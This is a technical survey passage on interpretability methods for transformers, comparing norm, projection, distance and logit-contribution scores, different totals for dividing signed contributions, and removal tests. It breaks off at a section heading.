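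Evidence from training suggests that a sink doesn't need to oppose anything. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), models trained with an extra key whose value was fixed at zero moved their sink to that key and performed about as well as ordinary models. A model trained without this option could still come to rely on the first token's direction. Deletion tests give conflicting results on whether this happens. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that shrinking the first token's vectors made predictions worse, while *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports a negligible loss from setting them to zero.

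There may also be more than one kind of sink. In the largest model of DINOv2, a family of image transformers, Fesser and colleagues found that many sinks in the early and middle layers had value vectors less than 20% as long as those of ordinary tokens. Other sinks, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of normal length, and the heads attending to them wrote nearly the same vector at every position. These heads seem to broadcast shared information, although their attention maps look like those of heads that write almost nothing.

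The norm score separates the two groups because it includes the length of the sink's vector, but the within-head projection share may not separate them. If a sink gets 99% of the attention and its vector is a tenth as long as the others, it can still make up nearly all of its head's small output, so its share is close to 1, as it would be for a broadcasting sink. Projecting onto the whole block's output helps, because a very short vector then has a share near zero unless the block's output is also very short.

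## What the scores say about heads and layers

The same scores apply when the summands are the outputs of whole heads and blocks and the total is the residual stream. At this level, a later component can read what an earlier one wrote and cancel it, so opposing summands are sometimes part of how the model works.

### Four terms in BERT

Mickus and colleagues computed projection shares for their four terms in BERT after every layer, on 10,000 sentences from the European Parliament. The input embedding dominates at first, but its share falls to 4.5% in the last layer. The feed-forward term has a share of 40% or more in most layers. Attention's average share never exceeds 30%, barely more than that of the biases. The bias term makes up as much as 23% of the final vector and is the largest of the four terms at layer 11.

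Part of the gap between attention and feed-forward blocks may come from normalization. BERT rescales the whole stream after every block, and the feed-forward block comes second in each layer, so its output goes through one fewer rescaling. Mickus and colleagues ask whether anyone can explain a transformer by studying attention alone if attention supplies only 30% of its vectors. That share can understate attention's influence, because feed-forward blocks work on each position separately and depend on earlier attention for any information about other tokens.

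A term's share is also a poor guide to its usefulness. The same study tested how often BERT could recover hidden words when its output layer received only some of the terms. It used BERT's own output layer and, separately, a new one trained for each combination:

| Terms kept | BERT's output layer | New output layer |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 1.4% | 53.8% |
| Attention | 39.6% | 49.3% |
| Feed-forward and attention | 22.2% | 55.5% |
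| Feed-forward and bias | 48.8% | 53.7% |
| All four | 57.3% | 55.7% |

With BERT's own output layer, the feed-forward term, which has the largest share, is almost useless by itself, and adding it to attention makes the predictions worse. It helps only when the bias term is also included. The feed-forward and bias terms may contain large constant parts that cancel, though the study didn't test this. A new output layer could learn to correct for a constant, which would explain why predictions from a new layer are good without the bias term. On another task, telling apart the senses of a word, attention alone did better than the feed-forward term alone (66.7% against 64.6%), and leaving the feed-forward term out of the full sum slightly improved the results.

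### Lengths at different depths

Most newer models don't rescale the stream itself, so a vector of length 5 enters the final sum with length 5, whichever layer added it. Raw lengths from different layers are therefore comparable in the final sum.

Scores from different layers can't be compared to tell how much each layer changes the next layer's input. Every block normalizes its input, so its output depends mainly on the stream's direction. A vector of length 5, added at a right angle to a stream of length 5, turns the stream by 45 degrees. If the stream has grown to a length of 50, the same vector turns it by only about 6 degrees.

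*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) explains why streams tend to grow. At the start of training, all blocks write vectors of about the same length because they receive normalized inputs. The stream accumulates these vectors, so each new one is shorter relative to the total. Training could compensate by giving later layers larger weights, but most developers use weight decay, which penalizes large weights.

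To allow for this growth, Csordás and colleagues divided the length of each layer's output by the length of the stream it was added to, using Llama 3.1 70B on ten school math problems. The ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. The 8B and 405B versions gave similar results. In the Qwen 3 models, later layers kept up better with the stream's growth, and in Qwen 3 32B they contributed more than the early layers.

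Some decline follows from algebra alone. If every layer adds a vector of length 1 at a right angle to everything before it, the stream has length $\sqrt{l}$ after $l$ layers, and the next layer's relative length is $1/\sqrt{l}$. This curve falls fastest at the beginning and then flattens, so equal, perpendicular outputs can't explain a steady first half followed by a sharp drop. In the first half, the layers' outputs must have grown roughly in proportion to the stream's length.

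### Alignment with the stream

Csordás and colleagues also measured the cosine between each layer's output and the stream it was added to. They interpret a cosine of zero as the layer writing something new, a negative cosine as it erasing what is already there, and a positive cosine as it strengthening what is already there. In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine was near zero in the first layer, then mostly positive for a while, then mostly negative for the rest of the first half of the network. Around the middle it turned positive again. All the Llama and Qwen models they tested showed a similar pattern.

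This reading has two limits. Models may store many features in overlapping directions, and when a layer erases one feature while writing another, its cosine shows only the erasing.

There is another complication, which follows from the formula for the length of a sum. Let $\rho$ be the relative length of a layer's output $f$ and $c$ its cosine with the stream $h$ before the addition. Then

$$\|h+f\|^2 = \|h\|^2\,(1 + 2\rho c + \rho^2), \qquad \text{projection share of } f = \frac{\rho c + \rho^2}{1 + 2\rho c + \rho^2}$$

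Here the projection share uses the new stream, $h + f$, as the total. It is negative only if $c$ is below $-\rho$. The Euclidean distance score reaches zero earlier, when $c$ is $-\rho/2$. For a layer whose output is half as long as the stream, we get:

| Cosine with the old stream | Length of the new stream (old = 1) | Length lost if we delete the output | Projection share |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.02 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
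| −0.4 | 0.92 | None; the stream gets longer | 0.06 |
| −0.6 | 0.81 | None; the stream gets longer | −0.08 |

In the first row, a layer that counts as erasing by its cosine makes the stream longer and has a positive score under every other measure. The cosine compares the layer's output with the stream before the layer, while the other two scores compare it with a total that already includes that output. An analyst who reports that a layer opposes the stream therefore needs to specify whether "the stream" means the one before the layer or the total that includes its output.

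The parts of an output parallel and perpendicular to the stream also have different effects. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) moved the stream vectors in the middle layers of Pythia-410M by a fixed distance, either by turning them or by changing their length. At small distances, turning the vectors raised the loss up to 42.9 times as much as changing their length. But at a larger distance, changing the length cut accuracy on subject-verb agreement by 20.4 percentage points, while turning cut it by 1.6. Length can matter despite normalization because later layers add their outputs to the lengthened or shortened stream. Models with RMSNorm behaved differently, so these results may not apply to most current models.

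### Similar streams, different layers

The stream at one layer usually resembles the stream several layers later, and this too is partly a result of adding vectors. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, separated that part from the part that depends on the trained model. They averaged each layer's stream vectors over each of 10,000 passages, then scored from 0 to 1 how similarly the passages are arranged at any two layers.

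Suppose every layer adds an equally large vector that is unrelated to all the others. The stream at layer 40 still contains everything that was there at layer 20, and the similarity between the two is 20/40, or one half. More generally, the similarity is $l/m$ for layers $l < m$. The paper combines the similarities of all pairs into an "effective depth", which equals the number of layers $L$ if no two layers' streams resemble each other. Here the formula gives $2L/(L+1)$, which is always below 2, even though every layer writes something new.

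Fifteen of the sixteen language models in the study were 20 to 44% below this value. Accounting for the measured similarities between the layers' outputs more than closed the gap, while accounting for the outputs' actual sizes didn't close it. This indicates that trained layers write correlated vectors. It doesn't show that late layers do nothing, and Csordás and colleagues found that skipping them still changes the current prediction.

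The first token can distort such measurements. At layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, the stream vector at the first position reaches 310 times the usual length. When Gahtan and colleagues left this position out, the model's gap rose from 24% to 41%. An average of raw lengths over all positions would be even more sensitive to the first position.

### Heads that erase another head's output

Janiak and colleagues found that six third-layer heads in their four-layer model respond to one first-layer head's output by removing most of it. They call this memory management. Typically only about 12% of the output remains after the third attention block. The stream has only 512 dimensions, which many more neurons and heads share, so removing a vector after other components have used it may free up space.

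The scores give very different results for such a pair. Suppose the writer adds $(10, 0)$, the erasing heads together add $(-9, 0)$, and everything else adds $(0, 30)$, so the final stream is $(1, 30)$. Let the token's direction be $(0.2, 0.1)$, with any scale already included.

| | Length | ALTI share | Projection share | Logit contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | 10 | 0 | 0.011 | 2 |
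| Erasing heads | 9 | 0 | −0.010 | −1.8 |
| Everything else | 30 | 1 | 0.999 | 3 |

The outputs of the writer and the erasing heads make up 39% of the summed vector lengths, although together these outputs add up to almost nothing. ALTI gives both a score of zero. Their projection shares are tiny and have opposite signs, while their logit contributions are large and nearly cancel.

In the real model, the logit contributions cancel less completely than in this example. The erasing heads typically remove 91% of the writer's output along the direction it wrote, but on average they offset only about 61% of its contribution to the logit difference between the model's top two tokens. The two figures measure different things, because the 61% covers only what the erasing heads write because of the writer, and those heads can also write in other directions that affect the logits.

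A small change in the heads' outputs can also flip the signs of the projection shares. In a quarter of cases, the erasing heads removed 113% or more of the writer's output. If they add $(-11.3, 0)$ in the example, the final stream becomes $(-1.3, 30)$. The writer's share is then negative and the erasing heads' share is positive, but the logit contributions keep their signs.

The scores against the final stream don't show what the writer's output was used for. If a second-layer head used that output, we would need to score the writer against the stream that head reads. In the example, the stream before the erasure is $(10, 30)$, and the writer has a projection share of 10% and an ALTI share of 25%.

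A writer's projection share can fall without erasure. If later layers add another $(0, 30)$ without opposing the writer, its share still drops from 10% to 2.7% because the stream has grown. The ratio that Janiak and colleagues used divides by the writer's squared length instead of the total's, so it stays at 1 in this case and can distinguish erasure from dilution.

Large summands can also cancel without one of them responding to the other. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* studies a one-layer transformer without normalization, so its sums need no frozen scale. One feature in the feed-forward block receives information about a token's position both directly and through attention. These two inputs vary in opposite directions and add up to a nearly constant value, so the feature barely depends on position, even though its largest positive weights are the direct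 ones from positions.

### Heads that lower the correct token's logit

Some heads work against the model's prediction. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found two in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word here is "Mary". Across such sentences, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's.

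To find the heads that directly affect this difference, they replaced one head's output at a time with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, while holding the other heads fixed. Three heads, which they call name movers, strongly raised the difference. Two others, 10.7 and 11.10 (numbered by layer and head, starting from 0), strongly lowered it. These negative name movers also attend to names, but their output lowers the logit of the name they attend to. When they reversed the sign of what these heads would write for a name, that name was among the top five tokens 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head.

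A norm score can't distinguish the two kinds of heads. If $d$ is the direction for the difference between the names and $\sigma$ the frozen scale, a head's logit contribution is $\ell = d \cdot z/\sigma$, so its output can't be shorter than

$$\|z\| \ge \frac{\sigma\,|\ell|}{\|d\|}$$

A contribution of −2 requires the same minimum vector length as one of +2. Ranking heads by length would therefore tend to put strong negative heads near the top with the name movers, without showing that their effects are opposite. A projection share wouldn't reliably distinguish them either, because a head's output can point partly along the stream's overall direction and still lower the correct name's logit, as vector $a$ did in the worked example.

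A set of heads can come close to the model's logit difference even if it omits the negative heads. Wang and colleagues compared their full set of heads for the task with a simpler set that left out them and several others. With all heads outside the set being tested disabled, the simpler set came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, while the full set was off by 0.46.

Wang and colleagues suggested that training might produce heads that lower the correct answer's logit because they hedge against confident mistakes. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues later worked out what head 10.7 does on ordinary text. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. This mechanism accounts for 76.9%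 of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions, and the head lowers the model's average loss.

The same behavior can therefore produce a positive or a negative contribution. In the sentence about Mary and John, the correct answer is a repeated word, so the head's contribution to it is negative. In the other sentence, its contribution to "war" over "love" is positive. A negative logit contribution on a narrow set of prompts doesn't show that a head is harmful, or even that it usually opposes the correct token. McDougall and colleagues also warn that methods that look only for positive components will miss such heads and explain the model unfaithfully. Methods that clip negative scores have the same problem.

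### Attention and feed-forward blocks on a forbidden word

A logit contribution measures how much a component adds to the logit of one chosen token, and the component may add more to another token's logit. In the one-layer model, the last token of "ACETYLCHOLINE" is "E". The direct path from the current token, the attention block and the feed-forward block each make their largest contribution to a different wrong token. "E" gets the highest logit because all three contribute fairly strongly to it.

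Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, used logit contributions to study instructions not to say a particular word. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 2,500 prompts with one word each, under an instruction that ruled out the natural answer. For 903 of the prompts, the model would have given the forbidden word a probability of at least 80% without the instruction. It still used the word in 438 of these cases. The average contributions of the last layer to the forbidden word's logit were:

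| | Attention | Feed-forward | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model avoided the word | −1.18 | 9.66 | 8.48 |
| Model used the word | −0.78 | 12.43 | 11.65 |

Attention pushes against the word in the last three layers, while the feed-forward blocks push toward it in all of the last six. The feed-forward block accounts for most of the difference between the two rows (2.77 of 3.17). Each figure is a total over many heads or neurons, whose contributions may largely cancel.

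Rana didn't center the logits, so a contribution may include an amount that raises every logit equally. Rana also sorted the prompts by whether the model's top answer was the forbidden word, so we would expect higher contributions to that word in the group where it was. This accounts for part of the difference between the rows.

The table also doesn't show that the feed-forward block is responsible for most of the difference. Without the instruction, both groups had nearly the same contributions. The instruction comes before the position where the model produces its answer, and only attention can move information between positions, so whatever changed the feed-forward block's output must have arrived through attention, in the same layer or an earlier one. In the logit contribution, this change is counted under the feed-forward block because that block wrote the final vector.

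## What to divide by when contributions have opposite signs

A logit contribution of 2 is hard to judge on its own, so researchers often turn contributions into percentages, or count how many components it takes to reach 90% of a logit. Both methods need a total to divide by. There is only one possible total when every contribution is positive, but there are at least three when some are negative, and the choice between them can change the count from a few dozen components to tens of thousands.

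### Three totals

For signed contributions $\kappa_1, \dots, \kappa_n$, the net total, the positive total and the absolute total are

$$N = \sum_i \kappa_i, \qquad P = \sum_i \max(\kappa_i, 0), \qquad A = \sum_i |\kappa_i|$$

The net total $N$ is the quantity we want to explain, such as a logit. The positive total $P$ leaves out the negative contributions, while the absolute total $A$ adds their absolute values. If the opposing mass $M$ is the sum of those absolute values, then $N = P - M$ and $A = P + M$.

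Three contributions of 8, 4 and −9 have the following shares:

| Contribution | Share of net total (3) | Share of positive total (12) | Share of absolute total (21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 267% | 67% | 38% |
| 4 | 133% | 33% | 19% |
| −9 | −300% | −75% | −43% |
| Sum | 100% | 25% | 14% |

Only dividing by the net total gives shares that sum to 100%, but these shares can be enormous. Dividing by the absolute total keeps every share between −100% and 100%. Dividing by the positive total keeps positive shares at or below 100%, but a negative share can fall below −100% because one negative contribution can be larger in magnitude than all the positive ones combined.

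The positive and absolute totals also depend on how finely the analyst splits the sum. If we merge 4 and −9 into −5, the net total is still 3, but the positive total falls to 8 and the absolute total to 13. The first contribution is still 8, but its share rises from 67% to 100% of the positive total and from 38% to 62% of the absolute total.

### How many components make up a prediction?

Oskin measured how much the choice of divisor matters. Oskin trained the main model from scratch on web text, using the GPT-2 Small architecture without biases. A component is either a feed-forward neuron or a channel of an attention head (one of the 64 entries in the head's output before multiplication by $W_O$). Each of the 12 layers has 3,072 neurons and 768 channels, for a total of 46,080 components.

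The test used 115 predictions in which the model gave its top token a probability of at least 30%. For each one, Oskin computed every component's centered logit contribution to that token and counted how many components it took to reach 90% of each total. The median count was 53 for the net total, 11,974 for the positive total and 23,971 for the absolute total.

The net and absolute counts differ so much because most of the contributions cancel. On this model, the opposing mass was typically 20 times the net total, and the median ratio across eighteen models was 7. In twelve models from other developers, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, the net count ranged from 31 to 330 and the absolute count from 3,291 to 210,394.

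Oskin concludes that a prediction depends on a few dozen components, and that the large counts are wrong because they include the opposing mass as part of the answer. Whether this follows depends on what the opposing mass is and how the net count works.

### Is the opposing mass housekeeping?

Oskin argues that the opposing contributions are a side effect of moving information between layers and keeping many features organized in one shared stream, rather than the work of a circuit dedicated to pushing the predicted token down.

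One piece of evidence comes from pairs of positions that have the same last four tokens but different confident predictions, X at one and Y at the other. If the model had a circuit for rejecting X, it should show up where the model predicts Y. At those positions in the main model, the contributions pushing X down totaled 0.96 times those pushing it up. The ratio was 0.97 for another token from the model's top fifty and 1.02 for a random token. The negative contributions weren't unusually concentrated either. It took 26% of all components to reach 90% of their total, the same as after Oskin shuffled the signs of the contributions.

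So the opposing mass looks much the same whichever token we score, which is good evidence against a large rival circuit. A small one could still go unnoticed in a total over tens of thousands of components. GPT-2 Small gave similar results on this test even though it contains the copy suppression head that McDougall and colleagues described. Oskin also looked for single components that switch to opposing X where X loses and found nothing unusual, but this search could miss a head that spreads its effect over 64 channels.

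The other evidence is that much of what a layer writes is predictable. For each layer, Oskin fitted one fixed linear map from the incoming stream to the outgoing stream, then tested it on new positions. In the median layer, the map accounted for 74% of the length of what the layer added, or about 55% of the squared length. These figures describe the whole vector, not just the part along the token's direction, so they don't show that the canceling logit contributions come from the predictable part. The predictable part also matters to the prediction, since the maps alone produced the right token in a quarter of cases.

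If the opposing mass is housekeeping, most of the positive mass must be housekeeping too, because the two are nearly equal. The net count adds up the largest positive contributions whether or not they are housekeeping.

This caused a failure in one of the five successful training runs of the main model. Four attention channels in an early layer wrote almost the same large values at every position, and the net count fell to one or two components. In the paired-position test, the net total was negative in 39% of pairs. When Oskin subtracted each component's average output, the count rose to 94 and the share of negative totals fell to 3%. In the main model, these averages make up about three quarters of the mass on both sides, but subtracting them left the count in the tens.

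### Why the net count is so small

If the opposing mass is 20 times the net total, the positive mass is 21 times the net total. Reaching 90% of the net then takes only 4.3% of the positive mass, which a few large contributions can supply regardless of the values of the others.

For example, take two large contributions of 6 and 4, a hundred contributions of 1, and a varying number of contributions of −1. The table shows how many we need for 90% of each total:

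| Number of −1s | Net total | Count, net | Count, positive | Count, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| 80 | 30 | 19 | 91 | 163 |
| 100 | 10 | 2 | 91 | 181 |
| 105 | 5 | 1 | 91 | 186 |

The positive contributions are the same in every row. The net count falls from 91 to 1 only because more small opposing terms reduce the total. A low net count can therefore mean that a few components dominate, that the contributions largely cancel, or both.

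If the 46,080 contributions were random draws from a bell curve whose average made the opposing mass 20 times the net, the counts would be about 280, 15,000 and 30,000. Oskin's counts were 53, 11,974 and 23,971. The real contributions are more concentrated than the random ones, with a net count about a fifth as large. But cancellation alone would produce most of the 452-fold gap between 53 and 23,971, even if no component had any particular role.

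Oskin also reports that the net count depends little on the 90% threshold. Across five models, lowering it to 80% reduced the count by 18 to 25%, and raising it to 99% increased the count by 16 to 25%. This is weaker support than it seems because, with this much cancellation, the whole range from 80% to 99% of the net covers less than 1% of the positive mass, so the count can't change much.

The contributions of the top 53 components add up to 90% of the net total, but the other 46,027 components also make large contributions, which nearly cancel. With an opposing mass of 20 times the net, these contributions total about 20.1 times the net in favor of the token and 20 times the net against it. If the opposing mass were just 5% smaller, the net total would double. Oskin's removal tests are separate evidence that the top-ranked components matter more than randomly chosen ones.

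The size of a component also matters. When Oskin counted whole heads instead of channels, the net count fell from 53 to 24, and attention's share of the components rose from 27% to 45%. Merging channels doesn't change the net total, but it does change which contributions are largest.

### Dividing again at every layer

So far we have divided credit only once, at the output. To trace a prediction back to the input, an analyst can divide a component's credit among the components that fed it, and repeat this for each of them down to the token embeddings. UNPACK, a method from *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026), does this starting from logit contributions and needs only one run of the model. At each step, the obvious rule is to give input $i$ the share $r_i / \sum_j r_j$, where $r_j$ is the signed contribution of input $j$.

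This rule divides by the net total, so the shares always sum to 1. But they can be very large, and each further division multiplies them. Suppose a component has a credit of 1 and two inputs, and that each input has two inputs of its own with the same contributions, and so on:

| Contributions of the two inputs | Net total | Shares | Credit without signs, one step | Credit without signs, three steps |
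|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and −4 | 1 | 5 and −4 | 9 | 729 |
| 5 and −4.9 | 0.1 | 50 and −49 | 99 | 970,299 |
| 5 and −5 | 0 | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |
| 5 and −5.1 | −0.1 | −50 and 51 | 101 | 1,030,301 |

In general, each step multiplies the total absolute credit by $A/|N|$. Both shares also change sign when the second contribution goes from −4.9 to −5.1. Checking the sum wouldn't reveal the problem, because the signed credit still adds up to 1 in every row where it is defined.

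In a real model, one component whose inputs nearly cancel is enough to give the paths through it far too much credit relative to the logit. Such components may be common. Oskin found that cancellation is even stronger in the inputs to a neuron than at the output. About a dozen sources reach 90% of a neuron's net input, while it takes many thousands to reach 90% of the sum of the inputs' absolute values.

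Oskin also traces predictions backward using net totals, but avoids the explosion by not multiplying shares. At each step, the method selects the sources that make up most of a component's net input and adds them to a list. The finished list contains 1 to 3% of a model's components. Each selection still has the weakness described above, which is that a small net total is easy to reach.

### A floor under the denominator

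Chen and colleagues keep multiplying shares but prevent the denominator from getting too small. Instead of the net total, they divide by

$$D = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_j r_j\Big)\cdot \max\Big(\Big|\sum_j r_j\Big|,\; \beta \sum_j |r_j|\Big)$$

The denominator has the sign of the net total, and its size is at least $\beta$ times the absolute total. With $\beta = 0$ it is the net total, and with $\beta = 1$ it is the absolute total with the net total's sign. Chen and colleagues use $\beta = 0.8$.

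At this setting, the denominator is usually much closer to the absolute total than to the net total. The floor takes effect when the smaller of the positive and negative totals, ignoring sign, is more than a ninth of the larger. For inputs of 5 and −4, the absolute total is 9 and the denominator is 7.2, so the shares are 0.69 and −0.56. Dividing by the net total of 1 would give 5 and −4.

One division can now increase the credit's absolute total by a factor of at most $1/\beta$, or 1.25. After three divisions, the total in the example above reaches 1.95 instead of 729. Over twelve divisions, the total can still grow by a factor of up to about 15. The first input's share also still changes sign, but the jump is smaller. It goes from 0.63 to −0.62 as the second input goes from −4.9 to −5.1.

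However, this method loses credit. The shares of 0.69 and −0.56 add up to only 0.14, so a single step loses 86% of the signed credit. If cancellation were as strong as it is at the output of Oskin's main model, only 3% would be left. The credit that reaches the input tokens therefore doesn't add up to the logit, and routes through components with a lot of cancellation count for less.

An appendix tests different values of $\beta$ on 15 short passages. The test, which the paper also uses to compare UNPACK with other methods, sets the input tokens' embeddings to zero one by one, once starting with the highest-scoring token and once with the lowest. If the scores are accurate, the predicted token's probability should fall sooner when the highest-scoring tokens are zeroed first. This happened in 53% of passages without the floor, about as often as expected with random scores, and in all of them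 with $\beta$ at 0.2 or higher.

This is clear evidence that the method needs a floor, but not that 0.8 is the best one. The average gap between the two probability curves was 0.046 with a floor of 0.8 and 0.053 with a floor of 1.0, so always dividing by the absolute total, as a floor of 1.0 does, worked about as well. The test also depends only on the order of the tokens, so it can't show whether the amounts of credit are right.

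### Absolute values in attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) divide by the absolute total at every step. They replace a model's feed-forward blocks with a trained substitute whose units, called features, are easier to interpret. For each prompt they draw an attribution graph, in which an edge shows how much one feature adds to another's input. With attention weights and normalization scales frozen, a feature's incoming edges, which can be positive or negative, sum exactly to its input before the activation function.

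The full graphs are too large to read, with up to millions of edges even for short prompts, so the researchers keep only the most influential parts. To measure influence, they replace every edge weight by its absolute value, then divide each feature's incoming edges by their sum. If $W$ is the resulting table of shares, the influence along paths of every length is

$$B = W + W^2 + W^3 + \dots = (I - W)^{-1} - I$$

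where $I$ is the identity matrix. By default they keep the features responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically reduces the number of features by a factor of ten.

This makes the calculation stable. No share is negative, and each feature's incoming shares sum to 1, so the strength of a path can't exceed 1 and the total can't grow from step to step. It also keeps inhibition in the graph, because a negative edge counts as much as an equally strong positive one. The researchers can still look up the original signs. For example, in their graph for a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, features related to basketball have negative edges to the output "football".

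The influence score ignores the signs of contributions, so it doesn't reflect any cancellation between paths. Suppose a feature gets 5 from F, −5 from G and 2 from H. F and G get all their input from token $s$, and H gets all its input from token $u$. The two paths from $s$ cancel, so the feature's net input of 2 comes entirely from $u$. But the influence scores are 83% for $s$ and 17% for $u$, so an analyst who kept only the higher-scoring token would discard $u$.

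The high score for $s$ is partly justified, because F and G each have a large effect. Removing F alone would change the feature's input from 2 to −3. The absolute total is therefore better for finding the parts of a mechanism than for estimating a token's overall contribution. Because influence is measured as a share of this total, 80% of the influence does not mean 80% of the logit.

Ameisen and colleagues mention a simple alternative, setting negative edges to zero, which amounts to dividing by the positive total. In the example, $s$ would get 71% and $u$ 29%. G would drop out, so the graph would no longer show that anything opposed F.

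Neither version can show complete inhibition, because by default the graphs contain only active features and so leave out any feature that others have fully suppressed. Researchers found such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku by comparing prompts about known and unknown names. Features for well-known people and things suppress a group of "can't answer" features.

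## Which score predicts the effect of removing a summand

A score can correctly describe the makeup of a sum without predicting how the model's output would change if one summand were removed. Researchers use removal tests to check whether a score predicts this change. They rank tokens or components by the score, remove those at the top or bottom of the ranking, rerun the model and measure how much its output changes.

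Two measures are common. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the model gives its original answer on input $x$, let $r_k$ be the top $k$% of tokens by score, and let $x \setminus r_k$ be the input without them. Comprehensiveness is the average fall in probability when the top tokens go, and sufficiency is the average fall when only they remain:

$$\text{Comp} = \frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k\in B}\big(f(x)-f(x\setminus r_k)\big), \qquad \text{Suff} = \frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k\in B}\big(f(x)-f(r_k)\big)$$

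A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Ferrando and colleagues set $B$ to 0, 5, 10, 20 and 50%. Removing 0% changes nothing and the formula divides the total by 6, so a comprehensiveness of 0.300 means an average fall of 0.45 over the four nonzero removals.

### What counts as removal

Deleting a token from the input shifts the position of every later token. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids this by changing the attention mask so that no position can attend to the token. Other methods set the token's input embedding to zero, or set its value vectors to zero in each attention block. For heads and feed-forward blocks, *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) multiplies the output by zero before it reaches the residual stream. This also removes the component's effect on every later layer, which a logit contribution does not include.

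Within a single head, we can calculate what each kind of removal does. If we set a token's value vector to zero but keep all the attention weights, the output moves by exactly the token's norm score. If we hide the token, the softmax divides the remaining weights by $1-\alpha_j$ so that they sum to 1 again. The change in the head's output $o$ is then

$$\frac{o-\alpha_j\tilde v_j}{1-\alpha_j}-o=\frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}\,(o-\tilde v_j)$$

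*DropKV* (Zhang, Gurses and colleagues, 2026) and *PeekKV* (2026) both use this result to decide which tokens a model can discard. To see how much the result matters, take an output of length 1 and three tokens that each get 10% of the attention and have a projected value vector of length 1. One vector points in the same direction as the output, one is perpendicular to it, and one points in the opposite direction.

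| | Along | Perpendicular | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm score | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Euclidean distance score, before normalization | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Projection share | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Change in output, value set to zero | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Change in output, token hidden | 0 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

Hiding the token whose vector equals the output changes nothing, because the other tokens already average to the same vector. Yet the distance score and the signed projection share both rank this token first. For this kind of removal, a value vector far from the output makes a token more important, while in ALTI a summand close to the output gets the higher score. (The two distances are not quite the same, since ALTI measures from the vector after multiplication by the attention weight.)

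The projection share $s_j$ still has a use here. Taking the dot product of the change with $o$ and dividing by $\|o\|^2$ gives

$$\frac{\alpha_j-s_j}{1-\alpha_j}$$

This is the relative change in the output's component along its original direction. Hiding a token reduces that component if the token's share is larger than its attention weight, and increases it if the share is smaller.

All these methods put the model in a state that rarely or never occurred in training. Ferrando and colleagues cite earlier work which found that such tests favor explanation methods that also delete or replace words, because of noise from the unnatural inputs. Chen and colleagues had a related problem with ordinary web text. For two thirds of their candidate sentences, the model's top next token was a newline or a punctuation mark, which becomes more likely as a test destroys the context, so they kept only sentences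 for which the model predicted a word with a probability of at least 10%.

### Distance against length in BERT-type classifiers

The removal tests of ALTI used BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on four datasets. Three were collections of reviews that the model had to classify as positive or negative, including the short film-review sentences of SST-2. The fourth asked whether a hidden verb was singular or plural. To separate the effect of distance from the effect of the Manhattan metric, Ferrando and colleagues compared norms with a Euclidean version of their score, and then the Euclidean version with the Manhattan one:

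| Score | Comp., BERT on SST-2 | Suff., BERT on SST-2 | Comp., average of 12 | Suff., average of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | 0.134 | 0.180 | 0.168 | 0.137 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.300 | 0.045 | 0.266 | 0.066 |
| Manhattan distance | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.295 | 0.054 |

Distance beat length on both measures in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, and accounted for more than three quarters of the total gain in comprehensiveness. Manhattan distance improved comprehensiveness in eleven of the twelve. (For BERT on Yelp reviews, the paper gives this score as both 0.221 and 0.255; the average uses 0.221, from the direct comparison.) On SST-2, the full method did better than integrated gradients (0.223), a standard method based on derivatives.

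This is strong evidence that distance works better than length as part of this method, but it doesn't show which score better ranks the summands within one layer. ALTI multiplies its tables of shares across layers before it ranks the input tokens, and the comparison did the same with the norm scores, so small differences between scores grow quickly. Suppose that, in each of twelve layers, a position takes 70% of its content from itself under one score and 90% under another. The path that stays at this position through all twelve layers has a share of $0.7^{12}$, or 1.4%, under the first score and 28% under the second. The two scores can therefore rank the input tokens differently even if they rank the summands in every layer in the same order.

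The method also doesn't use the classifier on top of the model, so it produces the same ranking for every class. In a review that the model classifies as positive, a word that pushes the prediction toward "negative" can rank near the top. Removing it would raise the probability of "positive" and lower the method's comprehensiveness. The good results suggest that such words didn't often dominate the rankings in these datasets.

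The advantage of distance may not extend to other architectures. *LATIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) applied the same scores to Mamba, a state-space language model, and checked them against known answers rather than by removing summands. In one task, small models repeated a string of 50 tokens, so each copied token should depend mainly on its original. With Mamba-2, length matched the known answers best on all three measures. Its average precision was 0.86, against 0.71 for distance and 0.70 for a version that combines ALTI with logit contributions. With the older Mamba-1, distance was best on two of the three measures.

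Pitorro and Treviso also matched words in translations. Length had a lower error rate than distance in ten of twelve comparisons, whereas distance did better in the transformer translation model discussed earlier. Part of the difference may come from Mamba's decomposition, which is approximate because of a nonlinear function inside each block. But a model retrained without that function had almost the same alignment error, so the approximation probably isn't the main cause.

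### Projection against length in language models

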